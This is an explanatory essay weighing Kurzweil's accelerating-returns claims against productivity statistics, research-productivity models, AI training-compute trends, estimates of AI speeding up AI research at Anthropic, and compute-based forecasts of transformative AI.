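The effect of a technology on the whole economy depends on how much people spend on it as well as how fast it improves. If computing makes up 5% of costs and its price-performance rises 30% a year, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If its share falls to 2% while price-performance keeps rising at the same rate, it adds only 0.6 points.

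Kurzweil wrote in the original version of his 2001 essay that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that its underlying growth would continue "at a double exponential rate" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, 2026). From 2002 to 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

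In a 2005 essay that a reader quoted on Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling worked out what the law might mean for productivity. He reasoned that if the pace of innovation doubled every decade, annual productivity growth might rise from 3.5% in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after. Output per hour would then have risen about sevenfold between 2005 and 2025, but it rose by less than half. This was Kling's inference, not Kurzweil's forecast, but it is hard to see what accelerating technology would mean for the economy if productivity growth fell.

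And it did fall. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, estimated total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016):

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% | 151 years |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 years |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 years |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 years |
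| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 years |

Productivity growth was fastest in the decades when computers were rare or didn't exist. It revived for about ten years as businesses adopted personal computers and the internet, then fell below its earlier rate.

Gordon argues that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed nearly every part of life, and that each of these changes could happen only once. Jet airliners are far faster than horses, for example, but passengers fly no faster today than in the 1960s. In his view, computing transformed communication, entertainment and office work but had less effect on food, housing or transport. He also expected weaker gains in education and an ageing population to hold growth back.

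The figures support Gordon on the past, but his claim that no comparable inventions are coming is a forecast. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings around them. Some economists expect AI to follow a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stagnates while companies spend heavily on training and reorganisation, and the benefits come later. That could explain a delay of ten or twenty years, but it doesn't support the claim that delays are shrinking.

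### The value of free services

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth slowed after the 1990s but argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. A smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars in GDP, although it is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as a computer that MIT bought for $3.1 million in 1963. Social media counts for even less because users pay nothing for it.

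He values that use by the time people spend on it. About 186 million American adults used social media in 2020, and he assumes they spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook. At the minimum wage, that time was worth $287 billion. For all social media, he puts the total at over $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue in GDP.

A trillion dollars was nearly 5% of US GDP in 2019. If all of it had appeared since 2005, counting it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. That would offset roughly half of the slowdown in Gordon's table, but it is far too little to double productivity growth every decade.

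Even this overstates how much free online services explain the productivity slowdown. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse, and GDP also missed most of the value of television and radio, which were free to their audiences. Time spent on Facebook may also replace time spent watching television. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that official figures had understated gains in computer hardware by more before 2004 than after, so correcting them made the slowdown slightly larger. The economist Chad Syverson found that productivity had slowed in many rich countries by amounts unrelated to how much they used information technology.

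Kurzweil could still be right that people benefit greatly from services that GDP ignores. But if most of the benefit of faster computing is free entertainment, the gains his law predicts are more modest than readers of his economic passages would expect.

### The revival of 2025

US productivity growth then picked up. In early 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that output per hour had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average annual rate of the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reported that other economists saw signs of AI's effect in the productivity figures. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that the information and communication industries had produced more with fewer employees in the third quarter of 2025, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth".

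One good year is weak evidence of a new trend. Productivity also rises when companies cut staff after hiring too many, which Brown thought had happened earlier in those industries. The average rate for 1995–2004 was also about 2.7%, so growth would have to stay at that rate for years to match the last boom. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to recent GDP growth and found that a single quarter at a 5% annual rate would be unremarkable, but one at 10% would be strong evidence that something had changed.

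### Nordhaus's tests

A better approach is to work out in advance what an accelerating economy would look like, as Nordhaus (2017) did in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*. In the paper's model, firms combine labour with information capital (computers, software and similar assets).

The economic effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily computing and labor can replace each other. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If firms respond by using three times as much computing per worker, they spend 50% more on it per worker, and its share of costs rises. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, its share falls, and computing matters less as it gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

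With an elasticity above 1, information capital eventually accounts for almost all production, so that

Y = cAK,

where Y is output, K is the stock of information capital, A is its productivity and c is a constant. If people invest a fraction s of output, and A grows at a constant rate h, then K grows at sY/K, or scA, leaving out depreciation. Output therefore grows at

h + scA.

The second part of the growth rate grows exponentially because A does. In the long run, output approaches a double exponential, the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's. Nordhaus doesn't need Kurzweil's assumption that spending on computing grows by itself, since a richer economy invests more in information capital, which makes it richer still. If the elasticity is below 1, however, growth in output per person eventually falls to zero in this model because workers become the bottleneck.

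Nordhaus derived five signs of acceleration from the model and added a sixth test for hidden productivity growth. He applied them to US data up to about 2015:

| Test | If growth were accelerating | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to say | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth rate rises | Peaked in the 1950s | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed |
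| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell slowly | Failed |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rose, though computer equipment's share fell recently | Passed |
| Hidden gains | Productivity accelerates in industries that *use* computing | No broad acceleration | Failed |

Two of Nordhaus's tests passed, but only weakly. He calculated that growth would exceed 20% a year once capital's share of income passed 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get there. Straight-line projections are a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate, and capital's share had begun to rise faster. It rose about 0.2 percentage points a year measured from 1990, but nearly 0.5 measured from 2000. Nordhaus couldn't say whether computing was the reason.

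In a separate test of 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, he found that people tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on things whose prices fell fastest. This shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception because its share rose as its prices fell, though the pattern was inconsistent across individual products.

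The tests may miss an acceleration in its early stages. When Nordhaus simulated his model with information capital improving 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth took about 70 years to explode and looked fairly ordinary for the first few decades. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that growth hadn't accelerated by 2015, but much weaker evidence that it never will. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* disputed some of the model's assumptions about physical capital but agreed that the results counted against an imminent singularity. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below 50%.

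It remains unclear how far capital can replace labour. A paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Building more will boost labor's share* (2025) examined 16 rich countries over two centuries and found that machinery replaces labour, while buildings need labour to go with them. If so, cheaper machines could raise growth until the economy ran short of buildings or people to work in them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Brynjolfsson's group updates monthly, now follows 12 indicators. Five of them cover three of Nordhaus's tests. It drops his test of capital relative to output, because machines that produced more and more would lower that ratio rather than raise it. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity. Four showed mild evidence of a transformation and two showed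 strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall, although its director was optimistic about 2025.

The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, may have little to do with AI. The lab compares recent values with the level of the trend in 2010, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Haver Analytics reports that labour's share of US business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before generative AI existed, and that the further fall expected from AI had not happened by early 2026.

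Investors seem to expect faster growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from spending on AI an expected long-run growth rate of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. At that rate, an economy would double in about ten years. But investment reflects what companies hope for, and those hopes can be premature. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable for traffic that took years to arrive.

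## Whether progress speeds up further progress

The growth those investors seem to expect would require technology to speed up its own improvement, and Kurzweil's law depends on the same feedback. Economists who study research model this feedback with an equation in which growth accelerates only under certain conditions.

### The feedback equation

The equation is

dW/dt = cNW^p

W is the level of technical knowledge, N is the research input (researchers and their equipment), and c is a constant. The exponent p measures how much past knowledge helps with new discoveries. If p is 0, each researcher adds the same amount of knowledge each year, however much people already know. If p is 1, each researcher increases knowledge by the same percentage each year.

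Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate, cNW^(p−1). Research productivity is this rate divided by N, or cW^(p−1).

With p below 1, research productivity falls as knowledge grows, so a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower percentage growth. If N grows at a constant rate n, growth settles at the rate g where the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty:

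n = (1 − p)g, so g = n/(1 − p).

For example, if p is 0.5 and research input grows 4% a year, knowledge ends up growing 8% a year, with no acceleration.

If p is 1 and N grows exponentially, as Kurzweil assumed in his derivation, growth is double exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic even if N never changes. With constant N, knowledge becomes infinite after 1/((p − 1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If p is 1.5 and growth starts at 10% a year, that takes 20 years.

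| Value of p | N constant | N grows at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth slows | Growth settles at n/(1 − p) |
| Exactly 1 | Steady exponential | Double exponential |
| Above 1 | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic, with an earlier date |

If p stays below 1, lasting acceleration requires research input to grow at an ever higher percentage rate.

### The research effort behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity for Moore's law. They assumed that the number of transistors per chip grows at a constant 35% a year, the continuously compounded rate that gives a doubling every two years. For research input, they added up research spending by makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives an "effective number of researchers", which treats spending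 on laboratory equipment as if it had gone to staff.

By 2014, keeping up the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell about 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an earlier version of the paper.

These figures imply that p is about 0.8. Research productivity fell 6.8% a year while the number of transistors rose 35%, so 1 − p is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Past progress helped a great deal, but not enough to keep growth steady without more researchers. If research input had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about three-million-fold if they doubled every two years. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to almost eight.

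A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this comparison treats very different achievements as equal. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. An early version of the paper put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, which means each researcher added over a million times as much density as one in 1970. This is true and explains why p is well above 0. But exponential growth requires equal percentage gains, and each of those still took more people than the last.

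The assumption of steady 35% growth is also wrong for recent years, because transistor counts fell behind Moore's law after 2000. Correcting this would make the estimated decline in research productivity steeper. A better objection is that chip companies also pay for research on goals other than density, such as processor design and energy efficiency. If the share of research spending on these other goals grew, the calculation exaggerates the decline.

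Crowding may also explain the decline in progress per researcher. When 18 times as many people work on a problem, some duplicate each other's work, so progress per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find. Either way, a company that doubles its research budget should expect less than double the progress.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for the whole US economy and found that research productivity fell by half about every 13 years. Kurzweil's defenders could say that returns inevitably fall in a mature technology and that new fields make up for it. The economy-wide result partly tests this argument because it includes the new fields. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the economics and science blog Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline.

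### The cost of chip factories

Each new generation of chips also tends to need more expensive factories. Rock's law is the prediction that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Costs have risen more slowly since 2000, doubling every six or seven years. A leading factory cost roughly $2 billion in 2000 and about $20 billion by the early 2020s. A single machine for printing the finest patterns can now cost more than $350 million.

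Chips can stay cheap even as factories get more expensive, because each new factory produces far more transistors than the last. But chip sales have to grow enough to cover the cost of the factories. World chip sales roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, from about $200 billion to $630 billion, while the cost of a leading factory rose tenfold. The cost of one factory therefore rose from about 1% of the industry's annual sales to about 3%. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, compared with three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) two decades later.

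### Allen's complexity brake

In a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued more broadly that further progress gets harder as knowledge grows, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was the human brain. They thought it was "getting harder" to understand "as we learn more" because closer study keeps revealing more variation. In terms of the equation, p would fall as W rises.

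Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

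In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read his 2005 book. He argued that the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, so the brain can't be as complicated as Allen claimed, and most of its complexity must come from repeating simpler patterns and from learning. He also rejected the idea that software had stagnated, citing the US presidential advisers' claim about gains from algorithms.

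The genome argument limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be, but it gives little indication of how hard that description is to find or understand. Mathematicians have spent centuries on problems that take one line to state. But Allen and Greaves underestimated what engineers could build without understanding the brain. Today's language models learned to write and program from large amounts of text, although neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how people do either.

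In Bloom and colleagues' data, progress in chips got harder, but slowly enough that the industry could offset this for decades by hiring more researchers. Kurzweil's double exponential requires p to be 1, and for chips it was about 0.8.

### Spending on AI training

AI developers have also offset rising difficulty with more resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five and a half months. Epoch AI's researchers found that before about 2010 it doubled about every 20 months. Growth in training computing therefore accelerated around 2010, but chips did not start improving faster then.

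Combining the total with Epoch AI's estimates for chips and training runs gives a rough split. Epoch AI found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and that training runs became about 1.2 times as long each year. More chips per run must account for the rest:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.35 | 20% |
| Longer runs | 1.2 | 12% |
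| More chips | 2.8 | 68% |
| All three | 4.5 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. They depend on how chip performance is measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew 62.3% a year, and at that rate faster chips would account for about a third of the total.

Computing per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year for GPUs used in AI research. Dividing the growth in training compute by this figure implies that spending on computing for a leading training run grew about 3.2-fold a year, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Over ten years, cheaper computing alone would give a 29-fold increase, and higher spending alone more than a 100,000-fold increase.

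Spending can't keep growing this fast. At 3.2-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $30 trillion in nine years, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. Spending will have to slow long before that. If it settled at a fixed share of an economy growing 3% a year, training compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, doubling in nearly two years instead of five and a half months.

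Longer runs will not help much either, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. If the finishing date is fixed and the developer can't change chips or algorithms during the run, the best length is one year divided by their combined continuous growth rate. With computing per dollar growing 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, that is about eight months.

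The supply of chips imposes another limit. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will take an increasing share of that capacity. At these rates, the largest run's share would rise from 1% to 100% in about 15 years.

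AI could raise these limits by making the economy grow faster, or by earning its developers enough to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in one version of their model. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of their budgets still come from investors. The effect on the wider economy looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

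### AI as a researcher

People have been the scarcest research input, since a country can't keep increasing its number of researchers much faster than its population forever. If AI could do their work, N would grow as AI improved. Suppose N rises in proportion to W^q. The equation then becomes

dW/dt = cW^(p+q)

Growth accelerates without any more people or money if p + q is greater than 1. Progress could still accelerate even if technology gets harder to improve, as long as AI adds research effort quickly enough.

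Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback, and people now often call it recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a note on the Cunningham paper by two of the paper's nine authors. According to the note, some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for fully autonomous research. The paper examines "self-sustaining acceleration", where progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed.

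Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined scale of benchmark scores by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They estimate the strength of the feedback in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken a doubling of research input.
2. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, if better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing.
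3. AI would have to double research productivity over those 4.5 points for progress to sustain itself, which is about 15% for each point.

The paper estimates from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that research productivity has risen about 9% per point since coding agents (AI programs that write and test software with little supervision) appeared. At that rate, productivity would rise about 1.5-fold over 4.5 points, instead of the required twofold. It concludes that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

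Their figures put the equation's p at about 0 for AI algorithms and q at about 0.6. By this rough comparison, the difficulty of improving algorithms has grown much faster than the difficulty of improving chips did. However, the two studies define research input differently, and a doubling of efficiency may not be comparable to a doubling of transistors.

The verdict depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the threefold one, and repeating their calculation with each of them gives a different threshold:

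| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers all stages of training, while the threefold estimate covers only pre-training. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other inputs are unchanged, the current 9% already meets the threshold. But research input may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would raise the threshold again. The 9% estimate is no more certain than the threshold, because it relies on engineers' assessments of their own productivity.

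### Bottlenecks

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that needs computation for two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process uses half the computation, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some kinds of improvement also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

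The computing needed for experiments could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. Thousands of automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing have been inconclusive.

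AI may also improve mainly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. That could speed up AI research without much affecting work where success is harder to judge. In its note, METR does not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, using a "recursive reproduction number". When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. According to the paper, a system could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress can also be fast without the number passing 1, for example when spending rises quickly.

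### What the laboratories report

Most evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies doing the research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index that rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did 26% of the company's AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

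Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records, internal messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating, so the company was using its own product to evaluate that product. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

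OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". A chart from the company that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Spending is an input, so the chart can't show whether research sped up. The company is now aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

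Speeding up individual tasks speeds up the finished product by less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people still had to review that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes review as the new constraint, an example of Amdahl's law. A later Anthropic study found that AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The study also found that setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

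### An outside estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence that AI research has accelerated comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

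The index rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so its faster rise means that effective compute is doubling in less time. That counts as acceleration by the doubling-time test. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

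Anthropic's earlier estimates varied widely. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company calculated a speed-up of 1.9 or 4.3 times, depending on which earlier model marked the start of the faster trend. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Sceptics could therefore look at the public models alone and see one jump in 2026 with an otherwise unchanged trend.

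The result depends on the method and on which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this lower figure may arise because the data understate how good Anthropic's older models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

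METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

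Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If both figures are roughly right, a 12-fold gain in each person's productivity less than doubled the rate of progress.

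A faster pace for one year doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing also grew during that year, whereas the test Cunningham and colleagues propose holds both fixed. But their equation suggests that AI's contribution was increasing. With p at 0 and research input growing threefold a year, a one-time doubling of research input would double the growth rate of efficiency at first, but after a year the rate would be only 20% higher than before the doubling. For the rate to stay nearly twice as high, AI's contribution would have to keep growing.

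In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review. It also found that people still led the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

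## How long-run AI forecasts use these trends

Forecasters use trends in chips, spending and algorithms to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Early forecasters estimated when a computer as fast as the human brain would become affordable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists some of their predictions. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s. Newer forecasters estimate when a developer could afford to train a human-level AI, which takes far more computation than running one.

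### From computation to a date

A compute-based forecast starts with an estimate of how many operations it would take to train the AI in question with the methods of some base year. It then projects how much effective compute the richest developer could buy:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is when the amount a developer can buy reaches the amount required. If spending takes a years to double, operations per dollar b years and efficiency c years, effective compute doubles 1/a + 1/b + 1/c times a year, and

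years to wait = log₂(operations required / operations affordable now) / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the requirement, a tenfold error in the requirement adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. An error in a growth rate is usually worse, since it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The formula also assumes constant doubling times. If any of them keeps shrinking, the date comes sooner than the formula predicts, so a forecaster has to decide whether to expect accelerating returns.

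### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy applied this method to "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train, so she made several estimates from biology. A guide by Epoch AI gives the middle value of each estimate and the weight Cotra put on it:

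| Comparison | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

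Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every row is too low. The "horizon" is how much experience the network needs before a change to it can be judged an improvement or not. The short horizon runs up to about 17 minutes, the medium up to 12 days and the long up to 32 years. For the bottom row, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ were alive at any time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 powers of ten. Epoch AI later built a similar forecast that didn't rely on biology. It used the measured relationship between a network's error and its training compute to bound the compute required.

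Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and that spending would then double every 2 to 2.5 years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. She expected better algorithms to halve the operations required every 2 to 3.5 years. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

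The row with the largest weight shows how the dates are calculated. In 2022, Cotra estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷. The medium-horizon network needs about eight million times as much, or 23 doublings. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, it accounts for two of those doublings between 2020 and 2025. If spending also doubles and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 1.2 times a year, and the remaining 21 doublings take until about 2042. If algorithmic efficiency instead triples every year from 2020, the same calculation gives about 2031.

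Cotra's 2.5-year figure for hardware was a compromise between two trends. Prices had recently been falling more slowly than that, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware, so she was unwilling to project the slower trend of the past ten years over several decades. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from specialised chips. In effect, she accepted a mild form of Kurzweil's paradigm argument but did not assume that progress would accelerate.

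Cotra's hardware assumption has held up reasonably well so far. In Epoch AI's series, the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 doubled every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than she assumed. Her millionfold ceiling is more doubtful, because it allows 20 doublings, while the central estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves conventional chips about eleven doublings in performance per dollar. She trusted her price forecast only until about 2040, and thought later progress might come from something like optical computing.

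Experienced forecasters did worse on the same inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that their median forecasts had the price of computing halving every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run doubling every 8.4 years. Putting these into Cotra's model moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. By 2023, their forecasts for 2024 were already wrong on both price and spending. One team admitted that five of its eight members had used faulty price data, and most of them predicted less computing per dollar than buyers could already get.

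The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output. With their own inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75%.

### Davidson's feedback model

Cotra's model does not account for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson (2023) added this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

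In the model, an increase in effective compute lets AI do more tasks. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, describes how this automation raises economic output, which attracts investment in bigger training runs, and speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper. AI can also improve software. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, the model covers only AI that developers reach by scaling up and refining current machine learning.

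Davidson therefore calculates hardware progress from the research that goes into it, rather than extending a price trend for chips, and allows a year between designing a chip and producing it. For software, his central assumption is that doubling research input yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. In the equation dW/dt = cNW^p, that return equals 1/(1 − p), so p is 0.2, which is too low for lasting acceleration while research input grows at a steady rate. But if AI did all the research, and its research input grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the combined exponent would be 1.2, above the threshold of 1. In this model, acceleration comes from automating research and doesn't require chip progress to have been accelerating beforehand.

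According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the forecast was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. The feedback also moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

### What went wrong with both

Both dates now look late to many forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Measured effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year in total. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it grew 200%.

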